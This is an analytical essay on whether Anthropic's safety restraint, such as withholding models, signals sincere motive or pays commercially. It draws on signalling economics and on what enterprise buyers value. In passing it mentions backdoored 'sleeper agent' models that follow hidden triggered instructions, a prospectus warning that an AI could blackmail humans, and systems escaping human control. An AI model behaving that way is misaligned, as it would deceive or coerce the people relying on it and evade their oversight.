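# Safety reputation as a commercial asset: enterprise sales, researcher recruitment and what restraint says about motive

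## The claim that safety pays and the doubt it raises

Anthropic is an American AI company that builds the Claude language models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president. Most of its revenue comes from businesses. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally required to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. It published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put its market value after the first day of trading at $1.75 trillion.

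Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and customers, job candidates and the public now tend to believe that it builds and releases AI carefully. Part of that reputation rests on restraint, meaning decisions not to sell, release or permit something for stated reasons of safety or ethics. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out. In spring 2026 it kept a model called Mythos from general release because attackers could have used it to break into computer systems. Anthropic's leaders also say that safety is good for business. If they are right, these acts may be weaker evidence than they seem that the company is sincere about safety.

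### What Anthropic's leaders say

Dario Amodei was making the commercial case for safety by July 2023. When an interviewer asked him what made Claude different, he said that many early customers were enterprises (organisations, as opposed to individual users) that cared a lot about a model not doing anything unpredictable or making facts up (Fortune, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023). By late 2025 he was describing "synergies" between safety research and building models that appeal to companies (Kahn, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, 2025).

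Daniela Amodei, who oversees Anthropic's commercial side, compared the company's publication of its models' faults to a carmaker's release of its crash tests at a Wired event in December 2025. The footage looks alarming, she argued, but a buyer who learns that the maker fixed the problem may well prefer that car. A month later, in the investment firm Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, she said that Anthropic's guardrails "drove demand for our products" and that competitors then had to offer their own. She described a similar effect on hiring, saying that candidates began telling rival companies in interviews that they might be keener to join if those companies, like Anthropic, had an interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside a model.

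Her bluntest statement came in a talk at Stanford's business school in spring 2026. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) gave it as "It's actually really good for business to be safe." The transcript that McDowell (2026) published makes the claim look narrower. There the sentence describes how things stood "until pretty recently", when in her account safety and revenue were "100% in alignment", and she goes straight on to say what has changed. Models now gain abilities faster than Anthropic can work out the risks, so being careful takes time, and customers have to wait. Her example was Mythos. All of Anthropic's customers would have loved to use it, she said, and it was uncomfortable to tell them that they couldn't until others had patched the weaknesses it might expose. (The student newspaper did report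 the discomfort, further down.)

A few months before that talk, her brother had described safety as closer to a handicap. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work, of which he thought it did more than other companies, made the pressure harder to bear. He said this in passing and put no figure on the burden. Patel had asked whether AI coding tools really help programmers, given a study in which experienced developers felt faster with the tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that a company with so little slack would notice if its tools were wasting its time. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treated the remark as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. The pressure he meant was to keep revenue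 growing tenfold a year, and Anthropic was not short of money at the time. It had just raised $30 billion, and its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion.

He also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that delaying the first Claude had "real commercial consequences", though it also set the company's culture. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he acknowledged that the science of steering models has "some commercial benefits", but he expected the race between companies to make it increasingly hard to address the risks of AI systems acting on their own. On the first day of trading, the Los Angeles Times reported, he called the push and pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

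The siblings probably don't contradict each other. She was talking mainly about what customers want from a model, and he was talking about what it takes to run a company that does work its rivals skip. Safety work can bring in sales and still use up researchers' time, computing power and months. Neither of them gave a figure for the gains or the costs, so their statements don't settle whether it pays on balance. Both also have an interest in what they say, since a president who sells to businesses has a reason to say that safety is worth paying for, and a chief executive who says that safety hurts is also telling the public how much he cares about it.

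### The sceptical argument

Suppose that Daniela Amodei is right about both sales and hiring. A sceptic can then reason like this:

1. Business customers prefer a supplier with a reputation for care, so restraint brings in sales that the company would not otherwise have made.
2. AI researchers prefer such an employer, so restraint makes them cheaper to hire and easier to keep.
3. These gains offset what the company gives up when it holds back. The net cost of restraint may therefore be small, or zero, or negative, and if it is negative then the restraint was a profitable investment.
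4. An insincere firm, one that values only profit, makes any investment that it expects to be profitable. It would show the same restraint.
5. So an outsider who observes the restraint learns little about whether the company values safety for its own sake.

The third step is a piece of bookkeeping. Write $L$ for the profit that the company loses by not selling or releasing something, $S$ for the profit on the extra sales that its reputation later brings, and $H$ for what it saves on pay and recruitment. The net cost is

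$$N = L - S - H.$$

When Anthropic withholds a model, $L$ is easy to see, at least roughly, and so the decision looks like a sacrifice. $S$ and $H$ turn up later, spread over thousands of contracts and salaries, where nobody can easily pick them out. An *apparent* sacrifice is restraint of this kind: it has a visible immediate cost, and nobody yet knows what it will have cost after the later gains. (Economists have a formal model of when an act does reveal a hidden motive. Roughly, the act has to cost more than a firm without the motive would be willing to pay.)

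The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the premises go beyond what Anthropic's leaders have claimed. In 2023, Dario Amodei's customers wanted a model that behaves predictably and doesn't invent facts. That is ordinary product quality, which a firm that cared only about profit would also supply. Refusing to release a finished model is restraint, and the customers whom Daniela Amodei described at Stanford were impatient with it. For restraint to pay through sales, those customers, or others, must value the supplier's caution enough to buy more from it later, even though that caution has just inconvenienced them. This could well happen. A bank can't inspect a model thoroughly, so it might take the supplier's public refusals as a sign that the supplier is also careful about things the bank can't check. But the fact that businesses want safe models doesn't establish that they will buy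 more from a supplier that holds models back.

A reputation built on talking about danger might even put buyers off. Fortune (2026) drew a lesson for Dario Amodei from the airlines, which kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its safety and security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people, which persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe", according to an aviation security expert cited by the magazine. The crash-test and airline comparisons support opposite conclusions, and only evidence about actual buyers can show which one fits AI. Kahn has a simpler explanation for much of Anthropic's success with businesses, which is that Claude has done better than its rivals at the tasks those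 customers care about, especially coding.

The fact that restraint turned out to be profitable does not show that an insincere firm would have chosen it too. Judging motive requires knowing what a company expected when it made the decision. Dario Amodei told Kahn that when the founders started Anthropic they had no idea how or when they would make money. If that is true, a firm interested only in profit would have had little reason to hold back a working chatbot just before ChatGPT came out, for a reputation whose commercial value nobody could estimate. By 2026 Anthropic's president was saying publicly that guardrails drive demand, and a profit-seeking firm in the same position would have had a much better reason to be cautious. The sceptical argument therefore applies more strongly to recent restraint than to early restraint, other things being equal. They may not be equal, since a company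 with billions in revenue can also lose far more by holding back.

### What follows about sincerity, and what doesn't

The argument does not show that Anthropic is insincere. A company that values safety for its own sake would also be pleased to find that safety sells, and it would hold back in the same cases as a company interested only in sales. Since one would expect the same restraint from either company, Anthropic's restraint should barely change an outsider's opinion of its motives.

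Sincere leaders would have a reason to want restraint to be profitable and to say so publicly. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes Dario Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes on safety and draws the rest of the industry along. Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that the trick is to find things that are both good in themselves and good for business. A rival that cares only about profit has no reason to copy a habit that loses money. The strategy therefore depends on restraint being something an insincere firm would also choose, and the better it works, the weaker Anthropic's own restraint becomes as evidence of its sincerity.

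Restraint can still benefit the public, whatever the company's motive. If attackers could use a model to break into a hospital's computers, keeping the model from them protects the hospital. Motive matters mostly for predicting what the company will do later. A company that holds back only because it is profitable will stop when it no longer is, and Daniela Amodei's impatient customers are one way that could happen. Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, the Los Angeles Times reported. Restraint that has been profitable is very little evidence of what he would do if a long wait were ruinously expensive.

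People sometimes confuse the sceptical argument with the charge of safety-washing, which means presenting a company as more committed to safety than its conduct warrants. The sceptic accepts that the company did withhold the model but doubts its motive. Anthropic has faced several kinds of accusation. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei denied to the journalist Anderson Cooper that the company was engaged in "safety theater", which is another name for safety-washing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, objected to its conduct, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI alike were "gambling with our lives". Kahn reports that David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win support for rules that it was best placed to comply with. Sacks's accusation is the closest of these to the sceptical argument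 because he also supposed that caution pays, but he thought it paid through regulation, whereas the sceptic thinks it pays through sales and salaries.

### Friedman's small town

The same suspicion about corporate good works is much older than AI companies. Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, an essay for the New York Times Magazine, argued that executives who spend company money on social causes are spending other people's money. He also discussed companies that only seem to do this, such as a major employer in a small town that pays for local amenities or better local government. Such spending may well serve the company's long-run interest, he wrote, since it can attract desirable employees, lower the wage bill and reduce losses from theft and sabotage. Executives are then tempted to call it social responsibility to earn goodwill for what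 they would have done anyway out of self-interest, a practice he described as "hypocritical window-dressing".

The hiring half of the sceptical argument is Friedman's example with a withheld model in place of the town's amenities. Friedman made up his example, so he could stipulate that the spending paid. A sceptic about Anthropic has to show that withholding the model paid, by comparing the revenue the company gave up with contracts and salaries that might have been much the same anyway.

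Friedman objected most to the sincere executive, who gives up profit that belongs to the shareholders because he thinks it right. He felt little indignation at executives who presented self-interested decisions as social responsibility, although he admired owners who refused to do so. On this view, a true sacrifice would count against Anthropic's management, which may surprise readers who hope the company's sacrifices are real. Anthropic has an answer that an ordinary corporation in 1970 lacked, because the people who bought its shares in November 2026 were buying into a company with a legal duty to weigh the public good against their returns.

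## When giving up revenue reveals a company's motives

The economists' model of when an act reveals a hidden trait began with people applying for jobs.

### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see how much education applicants have but can't tell how productive they are before hiring them. Education takes time, money and effort, and Spence assumed that this burden is lighter for productive people. He showed that an employer can then sensibly pay people with a diploma more, even if they learned nothing useful while earning it.

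His example has two groups of applicants, a less productive group worth 1 each to the employer and a more productive group worth 2 each. Getting $y$ units of education costs the first group $y$ and the second group $y/2$. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants won't get the education if $2 - y^* < 1$, and more productive ones will if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. If $y^*$ is 1.5, a less productive applicant who got the education would be left with 0.5, less than the low wage of 1, while a more productive one would be left with 1.25. So only the more productive group gets educated, and every hire confirms what the employer believed. Education here is a *costly signal*, an act that reveals a hidden trait because people who lack the trait would not find it worth the cost.

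Economists call this outcome *separating*, because the two groups act differently, which makes the act informative. In the same example, Spence also found *pooling* outcomes, in which the groups act alike and the employer can't tell them apart. Suppose the groups are of equal size and the employer asks for only 0.4 units of education, paying 1.5 (the average worth of an applicant) to those who have it and 1 to those who don't. Even the less productive applicants are then left with 1.1 after the cost of the education, more than the 1 they would get without it, so everyone gets it and the employer learns nothing from it. Any applicant who skipped it would still be worse off, because they would receive the lower wage.

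Education in this example is useless except as a signal. Spence allowed that real education may be productive, but if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it "may cease to have a signaling function". The sceptical argument about Anthropic applies the same reasoning to restraint. If restraint brings in enough sales and makes hiring cheap enough relative to the revenue given up, any company would have reason to practise it, and it may no longer signal a company's motives.

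An act can also be too expensive to work as a signal. Spence pointed out that if applicants could get only one or three units of education, three would cost even the productive group more than they would gain from the higher wage, and one would not distinguish them from the less productive group.

AI companies have a reason to build a reputation for honest signalling that Spence's applicants lack, a difference he anticipated. His applicants enter the market too rarely for such a reputation to matter, whereas a company that deals with the same customers for years can lose its reputation by cheating. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" in roughly this sense, for pledges whose makers will lose something politically, financially or in reputation if they back down. Withholding a finished model is more like education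 in Spence's account, because the company loses revenue at once, whether or not it ever breaks a promise.

Withholding a model is also hard to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the problems with signals of good intent, meaning how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it stands for. A company can publish a caring mission statement and change nothing, but it can't credibly claim to withhold a model that it sells to everyone. This doesn't answer the sceptic, who doubts only the company's motive for withholding the model.

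### A small model of restraint

Take a single decision to hold back a model. Write $c$ for the profit that the company gives up (the earlier $L$) and $R$ for the return in sales and hiring savings (the earlier $S + H$), so that the net cost is $c - R$. An insincere firm looks only at these two quantities. A sincere firm also values the added safety for its own sake, at $v$, which is the most profit it would give up on balance to get it. Then

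$$\text{the insincere firm holds back if } R \ge c,$$

$$\text{the sincere firm holds back if } R + v \ge c.$$

Spence's model can include something like $v$. He noted that people who enjoy education give up less on balance to get it. Likewise, a sincere firm gives up less on balance through restraint than an insincere one does, and the difference is exactly $v$.

Now put in some numbers, which are invented and could be in millions of dollars. Let $c = 100$ and $v = 60$.

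| Return $R$ | Net cost $c - R$ | Insincere firm | Sincere firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | releases | releases |
| 50 | 50 | releases | holds back |
| 120 | −20 | holds back | holds back |

Restraint distinguishes the two firms when the return $R$ is at least 40 and less than 100. For example, an outsider who sees the company hold back when the return is 50 can conclude that it is sincere. If the return is 120, the outsider can't tell from the same act whether the company is sincere.

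In the top row, where restraint earns back only 30, the sincere firm also releases the model, because the net cost of 70 is more than the added safety is worth to it. A risky release therefore doesn't prove that a company cares only about profit, since it may care about safety but not enough to accept the loss.

The model also gives a rough measure of how much an act reveals. A company holds back only if $v \ge c - R$, so an outsider who knows the net cost can infer only that the company values the added safety at least that much. The size of the initial loss doesn't matter by itself, though newspapers would probably report the larger loss as the greater sacrifice. A company that forgoes \$1 billion and expects to earn back \$990 million has shown that it values the added safety at \$10 million or more. If another company forgoes \$60 million and expects nothing in return, the figure is at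 least \$60 million.

A company's $v$ varies from one danger to another, although the example treats it as fixed. The same managers might give up a lot of revenue to keep a hacking tool away from criminals and almost none to stop a chatbot from being rude. Restraint over one danger is therefore only a rough guide to what the company would do about another.

### From an act to a degree of belief

Outsiders know neither $c$ nor $R$ with any precision, so they can't read the answer off a table. They can still use Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that an outsider starts out thinking it 50% likely that a company is sincere. Suppose also that a sincere firm would hold back in this situation with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. After seeing the company hold back, the outsider should believe in its sincerity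 with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

In the model, 0.2 is the outsider's estimate of the chance that restraint looked profitable when the company chose it. A sceptic who accepts everything else but thinks restraint is usually profitable might put this chance at 0.8. The same calculation then gives about 53%, so the restraint barely moves the sceptic from the starting point of 50%.

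The sceptic would learn more from a release than from restraint. If a sincere company holds back with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, a release lowers belief in the company's sincerity from 50% to 33%, while restraint raises it by only 3 percentage points. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Bénabou and Tirole (2010) describe a similar asymmetry in private life, where people earn little admiration for doing what any decent person would do but suffer great stigma for failing to do it. If restraint does pay, outsiders should watch mainly for times when a company fails to show it.

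Repeated acts of restraint are unlikely to be independent evidence that a firm is sincere. An insincere firm that has worked out that its customers reward caution will keep being cautious for the same reason, so after the first few acts, later ones add very little. If ten acts were independent, and each were as weak a signal as the sceptic supposes, they would together raise belief in the firm's sincerity from 50% to about 76%. An act that commercial motives don't explain would be stronger evidence than a long list of acts that they do.

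A more basic problem is that these probabilities are hard to check. The employer in Spence's model eventually learns how productive each worker is and can correct a mistaken belief about diplomas. Outsiders can't correct their beliefs about an AI company's sincerity in the same way, because sincerity doesn't appear in the accounts and is rarely put to a proper test. Two reasonable people might therefore use 0.2 and 0.8 for years without seeing evidence that settles their disagreement.

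### How rewards blur a good deed

In the small model, the two firms care equally about money, which is too simple. Bénabou and Tirole dropped this kind of assumption in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In their theory, people do good deeds because they care about the cause, want any material reward on offer, and want others to think well of them. People differ in how much they care about the cause and about money. An observer sees only the deed, which reflects the sum of these motives.

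Suppose for the moment that everyone cares equally about their image. If there is no reward, the size of someone's contribution reveals exactly how much they care about the cause. Once there is a reward, a large contribution might come from a generous person or from a greedy one. How much of an unusually large contribution should the observer then put down to generosity? If the two traits are unrelated across people, the answer is the fraction

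$$\rho(y) = \frac{1}{1 + y^2\,\sigma_y^2/\sigma_a^2},$$

where $y$ is the rate of reward, $\sigma_a^2$ measures how much people vary in their concern for the cause, and $\sigma_y^2$ measures how much they vary in their appetite for money. With no reward the fraction is 1. If people vary equally in both respects, it falls to a half at $y = 1$ and to a fifth at $y = 2$. Bénabou and Tirole compare the effect of a reward to adding noise to a signal.

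For an AI company, the reward is the return in sales and hiring. In the small model, restraint loses all its information at once when $R$ reaches $c$. Here it loses information gradually, starting with the first dollar, because outsiders are unsure how eager each company is for revenue. Even a partial return therefore gives outsiders some reason to discount restraint, so a sceptic doesn't have to prove that it paid for itself in full. But if outsiders know fairly well how much a company wants money, $\sigma_y^2$ is small and a moderate reward does little damage to the signal, so the discount should be small too.

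In their theory, the point at which a good deed becomes profitable still matters, because onlookers also judge how greedy people are. People who do a good deed at a loss seem to care less about money than most. Once the reward exceeds what the deed costs them, taking part starts to suggest that they care about money more than most. For the company, this threshold is where $R$ equals $c$. Beyond it, an outsider who knows the figures might reasonably take restraint as evidence of good commercial judgement.

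Some experimental support for the theory comes from blood donors. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women were willing. When offered about \$7, only 30% were, but when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% were. Among men, the payment made no statistically significant difference. The theory can account for this if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, because payment would then make donating less appealing to women in particular. That is an assumption, however, and the study measured donors' behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of how onlookers judge someone who is paid.

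Publicity casts doubt on motives much as money does. If some people want admiration much more than others do, observers are more likely to attribute a good deed to that desire the more visible the deed is. An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's limits on military use in this way, as a means of cultivating a reputation for responsibility and part of a broader strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. This is an interpretation, and a sincere company could have acted the same way.

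Anthropic can't easily avoid this kind of discount. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts are widely considered the most admirable but typically make up less than 1% of donations. Restraint that nobody hears about wins no customers or recruits, so if it came to light years later, for example through a court case, it would be much better evidence of sincerity than a decision the company announced at the time. Outsiders will seldom have such evidence, because it depends on the company not publicizing its restraint.

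### Expected and actual returns

In the model, $R$ is the return the company expects when it decides, which may be very different from the actual return. Suppose that holding back costs 100 and the company expects to earn back 50, but its safety reputation turns out to be more valuable than expected and the return is 120. The resulting gain of 20 is not evidence of a commercial motive, because no insincere firm would have given up 100 expecting to get back 50.

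It is just as easy to mistake a reasonable commercial bet that failed for an act of principle. Suppose a company can give up 100 in revenue for a 15% chance of bringing in 600 and an 85% chance of bringing in only 20. The expected return is 107, so an insincere company that doesn't mind risk will give up the revenue. It will then lose 80 in 85% of cases, and an outsider who sees only the loss might well admire its principles.

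What restraint ended up costing a company can't establish its motive, but it is useful evidence of what a competent company might have expected, especially one that had seen how similar decisions turned out. Evidence from the time of the decision, such as internal forecasts and board papers, would be better. What rivals did might also help, since they faced much the same market and would have had the same reason to hold back if restraint was obviously profitable.

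Even internal documents can mislead about motive. Managers who sincerely want to withhold a model may have to persuade less certain colleagues and investors, and the natural way to do this is to argue that caution will be good for business. Such an argument in a memo is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Recollections have the opposite bias, because leaders who want the public to trust them have a reason to remember expecting no commercial benefit. For example, Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic's founders had no idea how they would make money may well be accurate, but he made it years later.

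### Long-sighted firms

Restraint costs money now and brings its return later, perhaps much later, so how a company weighs the two depends on its patience. Suppose holding back a model costs 100 today and brings in 150 after five years. A patient company that discounts future money at 5% a year values that return at about 118 today, so it holds back even if it cares only about profit. An impatient company that discounts at 20% values it at about 60, so it releases the model if it is insincere. If it is sincere and also values restraint for its own sake at $v = 60$, it holds back, because the total of about 120 exceeds the cost of 100.

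The patient insincere firm and the impatient sincere firm therefore act the same way. An outsider who assumes that every AI company is in a hurry will calculate that restraint has a net cost of about 40 and wrongly conclude that the patient firm cares about safety.

Bénabou and Tirole (2010) distinguish three motives for corporate responsibility. First, a company may behave responsibly to protect its long-term profits. Skimping on safety, for instance, raises profit this year but exposes the company to lawsuits and boycotts later. Second, in what they call delegated philanthropy, a company may act on behalf of customers, employees or investors who are willing to give up some money for a good cause and find it easier to do so through the company than by themselves. Third, managers or directors may use the company's resources for causes they personally believe in, which usually makes the company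 less profitable than it could be.

Only the last of these corresponds to $v$. Under either of the others, managers who care only about profit can still behave responsibly. The long view also has a less attractive variant, strategic corporate social responsibility, in which a company takes a responsible stance to avoid regulation or to encourage rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is of this kind. If he is right, $R$ should include profit from favourable regulation as well as from sales and hiring.

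It is hard to tell the motives apart by checking whether responsible companies earn more. They should earn more if companies differ mainly in how far ahead they look, and less if companies differ mainly in their managers' private convictions. According to Bénabou and Tirole, studies across many companies had found either no correlation between responsibility and profit or a slightly positive one. They thought this hard to interpret, because a typical sample mixes all three motives and because profitable companies can better afford to act responsibly. A single company's success is even harder to interpret, and Anthropic's rapid growth is compatible with any of the three motives.

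The more common long-sighted insincere firms are, the more the possibility of patience should weaken an outsider's belief in a company's sincerity. Such firms are probably not very common. Pay and promotion depend heavily on recent results, so managers often pass up investments that would be profitable in the long run. Restraint is also stronger evidence of sincerity when waiting is hard. A company that might run out of cash next year has little reason to count on sales in five years' time, so if it holds back anyway, patience is a poor explanation. If the shareholders who bought into Anthropic in November 2026 turn out to be less patient than its earlier private investors, its restraint from then on will be somewhat better evidence of sincerity than its restraint before.

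### When the return depends on being believed

So far $R$ has not depended on what people think of the company's motives. That is reasonable for part of $R$. A bank that wants a reliable model can be indifferent to whether its supplier is careful out of conviction or greed, as long as the model works. But a bank that relies on the supplier to be careful about things the bank can't check has more reason to ask about motives, since a supplier that cares only about profit may be less careful with those things. Motives also matter to a researcher who takes a job to help make AI safe. A company that only acts sincere would disappoint such researchers, and the savings on hiring them will last only as long as they believe the company is sincere.

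Suppose, then, that the return has two parts:

$$R = R_0 + Mp.$$

Here $R_0$ comes from buyers who don't care about motive, $p$ is the probability researchers assign to a company being sincere after seeing it hold back, and $M$ is what the company would save on hiring if researchers were certain it was sincere. We assume that researchers consider any company that doesn't hold back insincere. We keep $c = 100$, $v = 60$ and a starting belief of 50%, and set $R_0 = 50$ and $M = 60$.

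If only sincere firms held back, researchers would be certain that a restrained firm was sincere, and the return would be 110. That exceeds the cost of 100, so insincere firms would start to hold back too. If all of them did, researchers would learn nothing from restraint, $p$ would fall to 0.5, and the return would be only 80, so insincere firms would stop. In equilibrium, one insincere firm in five holds back. Researchers then believe a restrained firm is sincere with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.1)$, or about 83%. The return exactly equals the cost, so an insincere firm gains nothing by switching either way.

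This is almost the same as the first Bayes example, except that the figure of 0.2 now follows from the firms' incentives rather than from an outsider's guess. So profitable restraint can still be informative. When a good part of the profit depends on being believed, imitation by insincere firms reduces the profit, which limits the imitation.

The result depends on the numbers, in ways that bear on Anthropic. If buyers alone provide a return of 110, every firm holds back and researchers learn nothing. If buyers provide only 30, the insincere firm does not hold back even if doing so would fully convince researchers, because the total return would be only 90. The sincere firm can hold back for that return, though it would not for the buyers' 30 alone. Restraint is thus better evidence of sincerity when its return comes mostly from researchers' trust rather than from sales. The result also depends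 on what researchers believe at the start. If they think it 90% likely that an AI company is sincere, the return is 104 even when every firm holds back, so all of them do, and researchers learn nothing they would have learned had they been more suspicious.

A company may have trouble appealing to both investors and mission-driven recruits. Investors will be glad to learn that restraint pays, but the same news gives recruits less reason to be impressed by the restraint. Bénabou and Tirole observe that people who want to work for or buy from a responsible company first need information about whether it is responsible, and a statement that safety is good for business doesn't provide this.

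A company in this position might look for restraint that is conspicuously unprofitable. Bénabou and Tirole analysed a similar case among charities, some of which ask supporters to train for months and run a marathon when they could simply give money. Committed supporters mind this less than lukewarm ones do, so it sets them apart, and charities that compete for them may demand it even though the effort does nothing for the cause. Competition for idealistic researchers could similarly lead an AI company to hold back whatever looks most painful to give up, even when something else is more dangerous.

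## What business customers buy when they buy a safer model

The return from buyers, $R_0$ in the model, depends on what they think they are getting when they choose a careful supplier. A bank and a software company may both ask for a safe model but mean different things, some of which don't require the supplier to withhold anything.

### From first use to signature

Many purchases begin with employees who try Claude, like it and ask for it at work. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its prospectus because they spread the product to their teams and then to whole organisations. A large or regulated organisation usually puts a supplier through several checks before signing, though the order varies and small firms skip many of them.

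A buyer's security team asks how well the supplier protects data and how easily someone could break in. It can read test reports and certificates, but it can't inspect everything, so a reputation for care may help. Buyers of Claude have also been able to rely on Amazon's reputation for security instead of Anthropic's. Dario Amodei told an Amazon event in June 2024 that customers might well wonder about the security of a startup three and a half years old, and that he would too. He said they could use Claude through Amazon's cloud service and not have to rely on Anthropic's security (reported by CIO Dive).

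Lawyers and compliance staff want to know what happens to the data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) lists questions that a buyer should ask: whether the supplier keeps prompts, responses or logs, whether any human can read them, who holds the encryption keys and which countries' authorities could access the machines. Most of these questions have factual answers that can go into a contract. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that taking on another company that holds sensitive data is a lot of work, because the buyer has to notify its own customers and update contracts. The buyer will also need documents to show its auditors, and a supplier that publishes its test results and safety rules has some of them ready.

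The buyer then tries the model on its own tasks. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps. Figma's head of AI products told Kahn that the company did so because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". A reputation for safety should matter least at this stage, because the buyer can see the results for itself.

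Buyers can't easily test for rare failures. Suppose one model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 50,000 conversations and another once in 100,000. In a trial of 5,000 conversations, the buyer will probably see no such answer from either (the chances are about 90% and 95%). In a year with a million conversations, the first model will produce about 20 and the second about 10. If each costs the buyer \$20,000 in complaints and repairs, the second model is worth \$200,000 a year more, but the trial almost certainly won't reveal this. Nor will a trial cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a buyer with no interest in a supplier's motives could sensibly pay for its reputation.

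A supplier's reputation for safety also helps protect the manager who signs the contract from blame. If the chatbot later insults a customer or leaks a medical record, someone will ask the manager why the company chose that supplier, and "it was the one known for safety" is a better answer than "it was cheaper". People in the computer trade used to say, for the same reason, that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. This protection has some value to the manager even if the model is no safer than its rivals, although how much it adds to Anthropic's sales is unknown.

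### What Anthropic tells buyers and investors

In *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales sheet from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in 2024), Anthropic promises business customers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". It gives no figures for these and doesn't compare companies that use Claude with companies that use something else.

The testimonials are marketing too, since Anthropic selected them. Kevin Chu, a product manager at GitLab, whose software helps programmers write and manage code, says that Claude "stood out for its ability to mitigate distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". He then praises its consistent and accurate code. GitLab wanted a tool to suggest code, and in such a tool a deceptive suggestion is much the same fault as an inaccurate one. An executive at nCino, which makes software for banks, comes closer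 to describing the effect of reputation. He says that one of the first things his company asked about each supplier was its policy on trust and security, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. But he adds that the latest model has "blown our minds", so even here the appeal of safety is hard to separate from the appeal of performance.

Anthropic also presents its research on catastrophic risk as useful to businesses. In the sheet, it describes its work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions, and warns that they could cause data breaches or sabotage in a company. It also offers customers its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, as a source of ethical guidelines for their own AI strategy. A retailer with a customer-service bot probably has little use for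 rules about models that could help to build weapons, beyond showing them to auditors.

Anthropic is more guarded with investors. In its prospectus, it says only that its "safety-focused positioning" may draw enterprises to it, which doesn't indicate how much of its sales come from that positioning. Companies disclose risks partly to prevent shareholders from complaining later that they weren't warned, so they have reason to include anything that could conceivably matter, and including a risk doesn't indicate how likely it is. Anthropic's risk section runs to 93 pages and more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, and covers the possibility that people will come to regard using Claude as "digital slavery".

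Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. The company can make both statements without having measured either effect. It also has reason to reassure investors that caution won't cost them much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

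### Which kind of safety would a buyer pay for?

Anthropic's sales material conflates three meanings of "safety". The first is product reliability, which means the model does what the user asked, doesn't make things up and is hard to trick. The second is restraint in what the company sells or permits. The third is research and safeguards intended to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control.

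Buyers can observe much of a model's reliability in a trial, and they have an obvious reason to pay for it. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work: "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" A manager at Salesforce, which sells business software, told him that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Salesforce is a partner of Anthropic's, so the manager isn't a neutral witness, but this is somewhat better evidence than a testimonial because the customers asked for something and got it. Both accounts are about reliability and security, though, and the sales that those qualities bring are not a return on restraint.

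Keeping a hacking tool from criminals protects every hospital they might have attacked, whether or not it uses Claude, so a hospital doesn't need to buy from Anthropic to get this protection. Restraint is easy to observe when the company announces it, and a hospital might take it as a sign that Anthropic is careful with patient data too. But a company that is strict about hacking tools can still be careless with its customers' files.

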